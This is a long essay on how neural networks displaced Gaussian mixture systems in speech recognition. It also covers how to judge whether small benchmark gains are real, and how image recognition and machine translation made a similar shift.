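Tony Robinson at Cambridge used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier sound by taking in some of its own output from the previous frame along with each new frame. Hinton and colleagues list it at 26.1% phone error on TIMIT. That was better than one context-dependent Gaussian system (27.3%) but worse than another (25.6%), and worse than the 24.4% that the Toronto students later had to beat. The idea was still a good one. Deng (2014), in *Deep Learning from Speech Analysis/Recognition to Language/Multimodal Processing*, shows a Google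 recurrent network with 13 million weights getting 9.7% error on voice search, against 10.4% for an ordinary deep network with 85 million.

Robinson's network became the core of a full recogniser called Abbot. *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system* (Hochberg, Renals and colleagues, 1994) describes its entry in the November 1993 ARPA tests on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. LIMSI, a French laboratory that used Gaussian mixtures, had the lowest error in the baseline condition of the main test. Abbot competed again in 1995, in a test with unknown microphones (Kershaw, Robinson and Renals, *The 1995 ABBOT LVCSR System for Multiple Unknown Microphones*), and in 1996, on broadcast news. In 1998 its developers entered a joint system with Morgan's group in Berkeley. Hybrids were therefore able to compete under common rules for five years,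 but they did not do well enough to make the other entrants switch.

A hybrid could win clearly on an easier task. Ellis, Hermansky and Sharma (2000), in *Tandem connectionist feature extraction for conventional HMM systems*, tested one on spoken digits with added noise. It made 15.4% fewer errors than the Gaussian baseline, nearly the same relative gain as Microsoft got on Bing voice search a decade later. But this baseline was a standard toolkit in a configuration that the evaluation's organisers had fixed, whereas Microsoft's baseline was a strong system of its own.

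### Tandem systems

Gaussian systems had years of refinements, such as methods for adapting to a new speaker. These were harder to apply to a network because nobody could say what an individual weight stood for. So in the same digits experiment, Ellis, Hermansky and Sharma also tried a compromise that kept the Gaussian recogniser and changed only its input.

They called this a tandem system because it runs the two models one after the other. First they trained a network to recognise the 24 phones that occur in spoken digits. They took its output values from just before the final step that turns them into probabilities, because those values are distributed more like a bell curve than the probabilities are. They then used a standard rotation of the data (principal component analysis) to make the values uncorrelated, which suits Gaussians. Finally, they trained the ordinary Gaussian recogniser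 on these values instead of the usual spectral ones, without giving it any information about phones.

The tandem system made 64.5% as many errors as the baseline, so its gain was more than twice the hybrid's. In absolute terms, Ellis (2000) gave average error rates of 13.7% for the Gaussian system, 9.3% for the network and 7.4% for the tandem. (By these figures the hybrid's gain is 32%, not 15%. Probably the smaller figure averages the ratios from each noise condition, while the larger one is dominated by the noisiest recordings, where the raw error rates are highest.)

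The next question was whether the gain would hold against better baselines. *Tandem modeling investigations* (Ellis, 2001) tested the method on SPINE, a set of noisy spontaneous conversations with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. *On Using MLP Features in LVCSR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2004) tested a variant on telephone conversations, adding the network's outputs to the usual inputs instead of replacing them.

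| Task and Gaussian system | Usual inputs | With network inputs | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE, phones without context | 69.5% | 47.6% | 32% |
| SPINE, phones in context | 35.1% | 35.7% | −2% |
| SPINE, in context, adapted to speakers | 33.5% | 32.8% | 2% |
| Telephone speech, simple system | 39.1% | 35.2% | 10% |
| Telephone speech, full system (men only) | 24.5% | 23.0% | 6% |

On SPINE, a gain of almost 22 points vanished once the Gaussian system modelled phones in context, as any serious system did. Ellis thought the comparison a little unfair because the context-dependent states had been chosen to suit the usual inputs. He thought the deeper problem was that the network had learned to label every "a" the same way regardless of the sounds around it, which discarded the differences that the context-dependent Gaussians needed.

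Zhu and colleagues knew that gains could disappear in this way, so they tested theirs by adding discriminative training, a better language model and a combination of several systems. The gain stayed between 6% and 8%. The next year, *Using MLP features in SRI's conversational speech recognition system* (Zhu, Stolcke and colleagues, 2005) reported that network features had cut the error of SRI's entry in a DARPA evaluation by 2 percentage points, a relative reduction of 10%.

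The gain was repeated on a hard public task against a strong baseline, which is as solid as the evidence for a small gain gets. It was also larger than the first deep-network gain on TIMIT. But it changed very little, because a laboratory could get the whole gain while keeping its Gaussian recogniser, adaptation methods and decoder. Zhu and colleagues still called Gaussian mixtures "the dominant paradigm."

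An error analysis from 2002 found that tandem systems and ordinary ones made different mistakes, and the tandem researchers took this as a reason to combine the two kinds of input. Deng's group found much the same in 2009 when it compared its trajectory model with a deep network, but took it as a reason to work on the network. Both responses were sensible, but only Deng's led away from the old method. Deng admittedly had less to lose, since his own model was too slow to put in a product.

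### What 22.4% would have taught the field

Microsoft's Switchboard experiments come close to repeating the 1990s comparison with modern equipment. The Gaussian system got 23.6% of the words in the test set wrong. A network with one hidden layer and a single frame of input got 26.0% wrong, and adding the neighbouring frames reduced that to 22.4%. A seven-layer network with the same number of weights got 17.1% wrong.

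If the researchers had stopped at 22.4%, the gain would have been 1.2 points, or 5% in relative terms. The network was also larger than the Gaussian system, slower to run and harder to train on a cluster. And Gaussian systems were known to reach much lower error rates with more data and speaker adaptation, which had brought one to 17.1%.

From those results, the field more or less concluded that neural networks were slightly better but took more computation and weren't worth rebuilding existing systems for. Networks had evidently learned something useful, though, so researchers thought it was worth feeding their outputs to the Gaussians. These conclusions were reasonable given what anyone could measure at the time.

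Even the 22.4% figure makes the older systems look better than they were, because Microsoft's one-layer network had thousands of context-dependent outputs and 309 hours of training speech, which no hybrid of the early 1990s had. Still, a 5% gain from a shallow network is about the same size as the 6% gain that started the deep-network work in 2009, so size cannot explain why only the 2009 gain led to further progress. In 2009 the obvious next step was to add layers and data and see whether the error kept falling, and graphics processors made this practical.

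### The case for higher error rates

Some of the people who built hybrids thought the field's way of measuring progress was holding them back. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) argued this in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*. An earlier paper with the same title, by Bourlard (1995), gives the core argument. After years of tuning, the leading method is at a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the error worse. Almost any sufficiently new approach will therefore raise the error at first. If researchers pursue only what lowers the error now, they will never reach a lower minimum, even if there is one nearby. One of Bourlard's examples raised the error to 130%, which is possible because the count includes words that the recogniser adds.

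Three results support part of this. Ellis's trouble on SPINE is a small example, because he tested new inputs with states that suited the old ones. The filter-bank result on TIMIT is another, since the standard inputs had unintentionally favoured Gaussians for decades. Putting a network into the Switchboard system with nothing else changed raised the error from 23.6% to 26.0%.

But no hybrid builder would have stopped there, because feeding the network several frames was normal practice by then. The deep networks that eventually won also didn't need the long spell of worse results that the valley picture predicts. They beat the best published score on TIMIT in their first paper, and then beat strong baselines on Bing and Switchboard.

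The field was also more tolerant than the argument implies. Hybrids got into the evaluations and the conference proceedings. According to Deng's slides, a DARPA programme in the early 2000s funded two "novel approaches", tandem features and the trajectory models that Deng was working on. Neither produced a deep network. Tolerating worse results gives people room to explore, but it doesn't help them choose what to explore, and most ideas that raise the error are bad.

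Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restate the argument and concede that the 1996 paper dwelt largely on methods its authors were proposing. Their more modest suggestion holds up better. They had rarely seen anyone submit a negative result and suspected that researchers were censoring themselves, so they wanted journals to judge an experiment by the importance of its question and the skill of its execution, whether the error rose or fell. A published failure that includes a diagnosis, like Ellis's on SPINE, gives other researchers a specific problem to work on.

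### Data, computing power, depth and outputs

A shortage of data looks like the weakest explanation, at least for the later years. SRI trained its feature networks on 1,800 hours of speech for the 2004 evaluation, almost six times what Microsoft used on Switchboard, and got a 10% gain. The shortage was more serious in the early 1990s. *Size matters*, by Ellis and Morgan, found at the end of that decade that more data and larger networks both helped, but its networks had one hidden layer and 54 outputs, so it tested only how a limited design improved with scale.

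Lack of computing power was a major reason. Switchboard's 309 hours contain about 111 million frames, and training the network's 45 million weights takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per frame. One pass through the data therefore takes about $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations. At 300 million operations a second, a fair guess for a good workstation of the late 1990s, that is about three years, and training needs several passes. Special hardware or a smaller network would have cut this time. But even waiting weeks for each result limits how many ideas a researcher can try, and researchers developed the recipe for deep networks through many experiments.

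Hardware does not explain why people chose shallow networks, however. Microsoft's shallow network took about as much computation to train as its deep one, yet its error rate was 5.3 points higher. People avoided depth because deep networks trained badly. The eventual fix, better-scaled starting weights, required no new hardware, but someone needed a reason to look for it.

Yu, Seide and Li (2012) say in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* that early hybrids had one or two hidden layers and used context-free phone states as outputs, even when the rest of the system modelled context. Researchers had long assumed that a network could not tell thousands of context-dependent states apart. This was reasonable on the machines of the time, because with 2,048 units in the last hidden layer, 54 outputs need about 110,000 weights, while Switchboard's 9,304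 states need about 19 million.

It is hard to say exactly how much each cause contributed. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) notes that groups' systems differ so much that a gain could come from a better network or just from better optimisation. Still, the results suggest that depth and context-dependent outputs each helped little alone and much more together. Deep networks with context-free outputs were roughly level with the best Gaussian system on TIMIT. A shallow network with context-dependent outputs was 5% better than the Gaussians on Switchboard. Depth and context-dependent outputs together, before any further refinement, were 28% better. If that pattern is right, a group in the 1990s that adopted only one of the two would have seen a small gain and had little reason to try the other.

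Ellis came close to the approach Microsoft used in 2010. He ended his January 2001 slides by asking whether there was "any hope" for tandem features on large tasks, and suggested using more training data and training the network on context-dependent classes. Microsoft did the equivalent for a hybrid system, partly to avoid rewriting its decoder.

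## How can one tell whether a small gain is real?

The first deep-network gain on TIMIT, a small phone-recognition test, was 1.4 percentage points. That is about 100 phones in a test set spoken by 24 people. With 24 other speakers, both systems would have scored differently, and the earlier one might have done better.

A small gain may disappear on new test data of the same kind, or it may persist but have nothing to do with the idea that gets the credit. Statistics can help determine whether a gain would persist. Finding its cause depends on how fair the comparison was, and most of the false gains that researchers have uncovered came from unfair comparisons.

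### Two standard errors

A test set is a sample, so part of any score is luck. Suppose that a system gets each phone wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. On a test of $n$ phones, the typical size of the luck in its error rate, called the standard error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Halberstadt (1998), in *Heterogeneous Acoustic Measurements and Multiple Classifiers for Speech Recognition*, counted 7,333 phones in the 192 sentences of TIMIT's core test set. Without glottal stops (the catch in the middle of "uh-oh"), which researchers often leave out, there are 7,215. For a system with a 22.4% error rate, the standard error is therefore about 0.5 points. A comparison involves two lucky or unlucky scores, and for independent systems the standard error of the gap is

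$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

which is about 0.7 points here. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when it exceeds about two standard errors, because two equally good systems would differ by that much only about one time in twenty. Here are three of the gaps from the story of deep networks on TIMIT:

| Systems | Phone error | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
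|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory model, pretrained network | 24.8%, 22.4% | 2.4 points | 3.4 |
| Old record, Toronto network of 2009 | 24.4%, 23.0% | 1.4 points | 2.0 |
| Pretrained network, best Gaussian system | 22.4%, 21.7% | 0.7 points | 1.0 |

The 2.4-point gap is clearly real, but the 0.7-point gap may not be, since two equally good systems would differ by at least 0.7 points about three times in ten. The gain that started the deep-network work is almost exactly at the threshold for statistical significance. Another of the Toronto networks, at 23.7%, beat Halberstadt's record, then eleven years old, by only one standard error.

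A bigger test would have helped, because quadrupling the number of phones halves the standard error. TIMIT already had a larger test set, with 118 speakers and about 36,000 phones, on which a gap of 0.7 points would have been more than two standard errors. But researchers kept using the core test because most of the published scores were on it.

### The same sentences and the same speakers

The calculation above treats the two systems as if they had taken separate tests. In fact they hear the same recordings, and a mumbled sentence hurts both of them, so some of the luck cancels out. Paired tests take advantage of this. One of them is McNemar's test, which Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, proposed for comparing speech recognisers. It ignores every item that both systems got right or both got wrong. If system A alone was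 right on $b$ items and system B alone on $c$, the gap in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A gap of 0.7 points on TIMIT is about 50 phones. If two unrelated systems have error rates near 22%, one will be right and the other wrong on roughly 2,500 phones, which gives $z = 1$, as before. If that happened on only 400 phones, with one system right on 225 and the other on 175, the same 50-phone gap would be 2.5 standard errors. So a reader cannot tell from the two error rates alone whether the gap is significant.

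Pairing matters most when a new system is a modified version of the old one. In *Sparse representation features for speech recognition*, Sainath, Ramabhadran and colleagues (2010) cut IBM's TIMIT error from 19.9% to 19.2% by giving their best system new input features. If the two results are treated as independent, that gain is about one standard error. But the two versions had a lot in common and probably made many of the same mistakes, so the gain may well have been significant. Pairing helps much less with systems as different as Deng's trajectory model and the deep network, which failed on different phones, so the network's lead was harder to confirm.

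Gillick and Cox warned that McNemar's test requires an algorithm's errors to be independent, and they thought it best suited to isolated words. In connected speech, one wrong phone makes the next more likely to be wrong, because the language model scores whole sequences. Here they preferred a matched-pairs test, which takes the difference between two algorithms' errors on each stretch of speech and checks whether the average difference could plausibly be zero. The same year, Marcus (1989), in *Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets*, suggested paired tests that also use each recogniser's confidence in its answers.

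Speakers cause a similar problem on a larger scale. A speech recognizer makes errors throughout the speech of someone with an unusual accent, so ten sentences from that person contain less information than ten sentences from ten people. Liu and Peng (2019) measured how much this matters in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*. The ordinary bootstrap builds new test sets by drawing sentences at random, with repeats, from the real one, and recalculates the gap between the two systems on each. The spread of those gaps gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true gap 95 times out of 100. Liu and Peng instead drew whole blocks, such as everything one speaker said in a meeting.

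In simulations where the true gap was known, with blocks of 30 strongly related sentences, the ordinary interval contained the true gap only 41% of the time, while the block interval contained it 96% of the time. On two real collections of conversations and meetings, the block intervals were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. The gains there were 1.5 and 1.8 points, measured on more than 160,000 words each, and both block intervals still excluded zero. Researchers using this method have to decide which sentences belong together, so *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (Liu and Peng, 2022) later estimated the blocks from the errors themselves.

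TIMIT's core test has only 24 speakers. If grouping by speaker made the standard errors 1.5 times as large, the 2009 gain would fall from 2.0 standard errors to 1.3. If it doubled them, even the 2.4-point gap would fall below two standard errors. Pairing the systems' results on the same test data has the opposite effect and reduces the standard errors, and the published error rates aren't enough to tell which effect is bigger.

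### Picking the winner

A significance test assumes that the researcher ran one comparison, but researchers run many and publish the best. Suppose someone trains ten equally good variants of a network and reports the one that scores best on the test set. On average, the best of ten independent scores is about 1.5 standard errors better than the mean, which on TIMIT is roughly 0.75 points. Selection alone would then produce a gain as large as the 0.7-point gap in the table. The true figure would be smaller, because variants of one network make similar mistakes and their scores are not independent. Careful researchers avoid this bias by choosing the variant on a separate set of speakers reserved for tuning, as Halberstadt and the Toronto group both did.

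Variants trained with identical settings can still differ, because training starts from random weights. Halberstadt found that the outcome of training Gaussian mixtures also depended heavily on the starting point, so he trained several models and combined them, usually four at a time.

One training run is weak evidence that a small gain is real, but machine-learning papers often rely on one. For *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten read ten papers from the main computer vision conference between 2016 and 2020. Five were the most cited, and he picked the other five at random from the 200 most cited. None reported any measure of uncertainty or ran a significance test. The survey is small and had one reader, and Trosten concedes that a score reported without them still carries some information. The most cited paper had over 82,000 citations, so many researchers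 evidently found it useful. A gain reported without a significance test is unproven, but the missing test isn't evidence that the gain is false.

Scoring software can also create a gap. Liao, Taori and colleagues give an example from machine translation in *Are We Learning Yet?*, their 2021 review of 107 survey papers on evaluation. BLEU, a score that measures overlap with human translations, depends on settings that papers often leave out, such as whether the text is in lower case. Changing those settings can move the score by as much as 1.8, while the top two systems on one ranking were 0.14 apart.

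### Unequal effort

Researchers know their own method best and want it to win, so they tend to tune it harder than the baseline. They may also build it on newer components. Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, is a good example. For years researchers published new loss functions, the formulas a network is trained to minimize. Kevin Musgrave of Cornell compared a dozen of them on equal terms. According to a news summary published by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, he found that accuracy had not improved since 2006, despite the inventors' claims.

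Liao and colleagues explain that the newer papers often used a stronger underlying network and more computing time for tuning. With those held equal, the best methods differed only marginally. A significance test would have confirmed that the newer systems scored higher, but most of the gain did not come from the new formula.

The speech researchers made a milder version of this mistake when they credited pretraining with a gain that came mostly from other parts of the recipe. They had changed several things at once, so the final score alone could not show how much each one contributed. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that this is still common in machine learning, and wants researchers to state in advance what pattern an idea should produce, then look for it. Deng's comparison of errors on short vowels was close to this, though he made it after seeing the scores.

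Effort can matter more than the idea, even on the most famous benchmarks. Liao and colleagues report that in 2018 a set of small training tricks raised an older network's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark, by four points. That put it ahead of newer designs that were supposed to have replaced it.

### Weak baselines

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, checked a decade of research on document search. They collected results from papers at SIGIR, the field's main conference, from 1998 to 2008, and at a second conference, CIKM, from 2004 to 2008. The papers used test collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards institute, so their scores can be compared across years. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, but *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues,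 reports no overall gain over the whole period on the collections for ordinary one-off searches.

All of those papers could have been statistically sound. Suppose the best existing search system scores 0.30 on some measure, and a researcher's idea raises a plain system from 0.22 to 0.25, a gain confirmed by a significance test. Ten researchers can each do this with a different idea and leave the best score at 0.30. Their ideas might all help find the same relevant documents, which the best system already found. Ellis's network features had the same problem on SPINE, where their 22-point gain disappeared once the Gaussian system modelled phones in context.

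The decade of search papers also shows that sharing data isn't enough. The researchers had a shared benchmark, but according to Armstrong and colleagues, most reported only their own experiments, so nobody had to notice that the field wasn't improving. Charles Wayne's speech evaluations had prevented this by making every group compare its results with its competitors'.

Similar audits followed in other fields. SPE's summary describes a 2019 study of seven neural recommendation systems, the kind that streaming services use to suggest films. Six of them failed to beat much simpler, older methods once those were properly tuned.

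Davis Blalock, then a graduate student at MIT, and his colleagues studied pruning, which reduces the computation a network needs by removing unnecessary connections. They evaluated 81 pruning algorithms, and the inventors of each claimed it was better in a slightly different way. But the inventors had rarely compared them properly, and Blalock's group found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. "Fifty papers in," he said, "it wasn't obvious what the state of the art even was." This is a weaker conclusion than Musgrave's. Pruning may have improved, but the published comparisons were too inconsistent for anyone to tell.

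People audit a field when they suspect a problem, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common false progress is. The 107 surveys that Liao and colleagues reviewed have the same bias. Still, the same faults appeared in fields that have little contact with each other, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

TIMIT had weak baselines too. *An Exploration of Large Vocabulary Tools for Small Vocabulary Phonetic Recognition* (Sainath, Ramabhadran and Picheny) applied IBM's recipe for large speech recognisers to TIMIT in 2009. Earlier Gaussian systems that used discriminative training, which favours the right answer over close alternatives, had error rates of 27.0% to 28.2%. IBM's system got 22.7%, or 20.0% when it also adapted to each speaker. Both results beat the Toronto students' 23.0% from the same year, so a well-equipped speech group could already do better with Gaussian mixtures.

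The baseline also kept improving. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks*, list the best Gaussian system at 22.7% error. The 2012 joint review by four speech groups lists 21.7%, from later work at IBM. The pretrained network with the usual inputs got 22.4%, which is 0.3 points better than the first figure and 0.7 points worse than the second. Chance could easily produce either gap, but someone who looked only at the ranking would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tables.

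Sainath and colleagues proposed their full system as the baseline for future work on TIMIT. They reasoned that an idea that still helps after speaker adaptation and discriminative training will probably help on large tasks too. They had seen one standard kind of input feature do better than another on some small tests, but the difference disappeared once they added the rest of the system.

### Rankings hold up better than scores

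Liao and colleagues report that studies of MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little or no overfitting to the test set. This is surprising because thousands of researchers have tuned their models against the same public test sets for years, and statistics textbooks warn that this should produce models that fit the test set and little else. Most of these tests involved sorting things into categories, and Liao and colleagues think that tests of predicting a number may be more vulnerable.

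(Leaks in the data are a separate problem. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, had duplicates in the training set. Scores fell by as much as 14% in relative terms when researchers removed them.)

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that the ranking of models mostly carries over from one data set to another, while their accuracy does not, even when the data sets are similar. Models that do well on the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10 also do well on ImageNet, and the ranking on ImageNet transfers to many other data sets. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web images and made it as unlike ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

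Pairing probably explains part of this. A harder test set lowers every model's score but leaves their order intact. The finding is also compatible with the audits, because it concerns well-known designs that many people had tuned hard and compared on one public ranking, whereas researchers in the audited fields had mostly run the baseline themselves for their own papers. A stable order among major designs is also weak evidence about which of two models is better when they are a tenth of a point apart.

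Hardt doubts that this stability extends to today's language models. They train on huge amounts of web text, so nobody outside the developer knows how much a model has trained on questions like those in the test. A weaker model that has trained on more of them can score higher. He suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it.

When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can also change the order of the leaders. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank on two tasks, and A beats B on one while B beats A on the other, so they tie. Now add a weak model C that places between A and B on the first task and last on the second. B drops to third on the first task, its average falls behind A's, and A wins, although neither A nor B has changed. According to Hardt, this can happen on popular multi-task benchmarks.

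### How sure does anyone need to be?

How much evidence a small gain needs depends on whether someone is deciding to pursue a method or to accept it. Many results as marginal as Toronto's fail to hold up, so Toronto's would have been a poor reason to rebuild a product. But Microsoft was only bringing in two students, and larger tests could show within a couple of years whether the gain was real. Requiring a gain of three standard errors on TIMIT would have delayed the work and prevented little harm.

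A real gain is not necessarily worth having. The standard error shrinks as the test grows, so with enough speech any real difference becomes significant. At TIMIT's error rates, about 1.4 million phones would confirm a lead of a tenth of a point, which no user would notice. Larger gains, such as the 10% that SRI got from network features, can also be real and change little.

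## Did image recognition, translation and search change in the same way?

Image recognition, machine translation and web search all moved to neural networks within about a decade of speech recognition. The results that persuaded each field to switch were large improvements, but the first results varied much more in size.

| Field | First neural results | Result that settled the matter | Time between |
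|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Phone test, 2009: small gain | Telephone conversations, 2011: large gain | 2 years |
| Images | Traffic signs, 2011: large gain on an easy task | ImageNet, 2012, and object detection, 2013: large gains | 1 to 2 years |
| Translation | English to French, 2014: ahead of a standard system, behind the best one | Shared evaluations, 2015 and 2016: clear wins | 1 to 2 years |
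| Search | Rankers of the mid-2010s: doubtful gains | Passage ranking, 2019: large gain | Several years |

### Images: contests that changed little

Object recognisers in 2010 worked in stages, and engineers designed most of the stages by hand. The early stages typically measured the directions of edges in small patches of the image and summarised them as a long list of numbers. Only the last stage, the classifier, learned much from examples.

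A convolutional network learns all the stages. Its lower layers consist of small pattern detectors. The network applies each detector at every position in the image, so it needs far fewer weights than a network with separate detectors for each position. LeCun had trained such networks to read digits decades earlier. According to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), convolutional networks saw heavy use in the 1990s, then went out of fashion when the support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, arrived.

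Neural networks started winning contests again in 2011. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues ran one on German traffic signs, with more than 50,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, and reported it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They also showed the test images to 32 people, who made more mistakes than the convolutional networks. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, gives the error rate of the winning network, from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, as 0.56%, against 1.16% for the people and 1.69% for the nearest rival, which was also a neural network. The best method that didn't use a neural network made about six times as many errors as the winner. The gain over the older methods was therefore only about 3 percentage points, but it removed more than 80% of the errors.

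By September 2012 the same laboratory had also won contests on Chinese handwriting, image segmentation and finding cancer cells. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported records on several other common benchmarks. Schmidhuber says that industry took a strong interest, and mentions work on steel defects with ArcelorMittal. He may well be right about industry, though he is an interested party, since his essay argues that his group set off the deep learning revolution in vision. Academic vision researchers seem to have taken less interest, as only one of the six teams that the organisers list for the 2012 ImageNet contest entered a deep network.

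Their indifference was understandable. In the 2012 lecture *Convolutional nets for object recognition*, Hinton says many vision researchers thought the lessons of digit recognition would not carry over to real objects, and calls this "a fairly reasonable thing to think." Photographs of real scenes have hundreds of times as many pixels as digit images, the objects in them block one another from view, and there are far more kinds of object to tell apart. Traffic signs are closer to digits, because people designed them to be easy to read and the contest images were already cropped around the sign. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a standard hand-designed description of the edges, reduced to two numbers per image, was enough to separate the main sign shapes.

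### ImageNet, 2012

The ImageNet contest was much harder. Each year from 2010, teams trained systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Because a photograph often contains several things and its label names only one, each system got five guesses per image. The top-five error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

The winners had an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, both with hand-designed features. (The categories changed a little between years, so the comparison is approximate.) These are the best results on the supplied training data in 2012, from the organisers' own history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014):

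| Team | Top-five error |
|---|---|
| Toronto (deep convolutional network) | 16.4% |
| Tokyo | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% |
| INRIA Grenoble and Xerox | 34.5% |

The three best conventional teams were within a point of each other, while the network was 9.8 points ahead of the nearest, a relative gain of 37%. Luck cannot explain the gap, because the organisers' 99.9% confidence intervals extended only roughly half a point either side, leaving the two systems' intervals about nine points apart. Most accounts give the Toronto error as 15.3%, but that entry used extra training images from a larger ImageNet release, so the fair comparison is 16.4% against 26.2% for the nearest conventional team.

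Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton describe the network, now known as AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had eight layers and 60 million weights, and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games. They found that splitting a larger network across two cards cut the top-five error by 1.2 points, normalising the outputs cut it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring outputs cut it by only 0.3. No single trick accounts for the lead. Distorting the training images and randomly switching off half the units in some layers mainly kept the network from memorising the training set. Without these measures, the network would have had to be much smaller. Krizhevsky and colleagues also reported that all their experiments suggested faster hardware and more data alone would improve the results.

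So the decisive benchmark gain in vision was large from the start. It still didn't end the argument.

### Was object detection the test?

ImageNet (2012) invited the teams to discuss the results on 12 October at a workshop for PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark. On that benchmark, a system has to find every object of 20 kinds in a photograph and draw a box around each. A box $B$ counts as correct if it overlaps the true box $T$ enough:

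$$\frac{\text{area}(B \cap T)}{\text{area}(B \cup T)} \ge 0.5$$

The score, mean average precision, rewards a system for finding many of the objects while giving few false alarms. Higher is better.

Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher at Berkeley, was sceptical of neural networks. Before the ImageNet contest, he told Hinton that vision researchers would need to see results on the realistic data sets they used themselves. In one account, he named object detection as the test that would convince the field, but his advice was about data in general. Detection came up at the workshop, where people disagreed about how far the ImageNet result would generalise. A year later, Girshick and colleagues, including Malik, wrote that the "central issue" of the debate was whether it would generalise to detection on PASCAL VOC. A system called R-CNN passed that test.

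The same group therefore published the test and passed it. This would be suspicious if they had chosen an easy benchmark, but PASCAL VOC was the standard one for detection, and progress on it had been slow from 2010 to 2012.

R-CNN combined an older algorithm with the new Toronto network. The algorithm proposed about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. R-CNN stretched each region to a fixed size and ran it through a copy of the network, which turned it into 4,096 numbers. A simple classifier for each kind of object then scored those numbers. PASCAL VOC had too few labelled images to train such a large network, so the group trained it on ImageNet first and then adjusted it on PASCAL VOC. The adjustment alone raised the score by 8 points.

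On the 2010 version of the test, R-CNN scored 53.7%. The best system on the leaderboard had 40.4%, and a popular, highly tuned older method had 33.4%. The most informative comparison is with a system that used the same proposed regions but hand-designed features, which scored 35.1%. Without a final step that corrected the position of its boxes, R-CNN scored 50.2%, so its learned features and simpler classifier together added about 15 points.

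The doubters had been right that success on detection would not come automatically, and scores evidently depended a great deal on how teams used convolutional networks. ImageNet added a detection task in 2013, and the winner, at 22.6%, relied on hand-designed features and used a convolutional network only to rescore its results. Other teams that used convolutional networks got 19.6%, 11.5% and 1.0%. R-CNN later scored 31.4% on the same test with the help of ImageNet's classification images.

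The 2013 classification results settled a more basic worry about whether anyone outside Toronto could get a network like this to work. Nine teams beat Toronto's 16.4% error, and most entries used deep convolutional networks. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year. In 2014, almost every team used these networks, and the winning error was 6.7%.

R-CNN appeared thirteen months after the workshop. By 2015 it was the usual basis for the leading detectors, according to *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* (2015). That year, Ren, He and colleagues replaced the remaining old part, the algorithm that proposed regions, with a network. They call that algorithm the "missing piece" in *A Brief History of Visual Object Detection* (2025). ImageNet's organisers retired the classification task after 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives that year's winning error as 2.25%,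 compared with about 5% for a trained person.

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at the top machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. Those who had succeeded with the old methods adapted more slowly. After 2012, researchers who stuck closely to their earlier topics published more papers, but the papers had less impact.

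### Translation: close in 2014, ahead by 2016

Phrase-based systems dominated machine translation in the early 2010s. They learned a large table of matching phrases from human translations. To translate a new sentence, they split it into phrases, looked up candidate translations for each, and searched for the combination and order with the best score, which came partly from a language model.

Neural systems replaced all of this. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained one network to turn an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and another to write the French translation from that list. A group of five networks scored 34.8 out of 100 on BLEU, the overlap score. That was 1.5 points above a standard phrase-based system (33.3) and 2.2 below the best entry in that year's shared task (37.0). The networks scored higher, at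 36.5, when they were used only to choose among translations that the phrase-based system had proposed. This was the same kind of compromise as the tandem speech systems, and a cautious team could have stopped there.

Long sentences were a problem, because the fixed list had to hold everything. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the network look back at the source while it wrote. For the $i$th word of the translation it uses a weighted average of its notes on the source words,

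$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

where $h_j$ describes the $j$th source word in its context and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. The network learns to set the weights itself, so it can draw mainly on the verb when it is writing the verb. Their best network scored 36.2 on sentences made up entirely of words it knew, slightly ahead of the phrase-based system's 35.6. On all sentences it trailed by 28.5 to 33.3, because its vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language.

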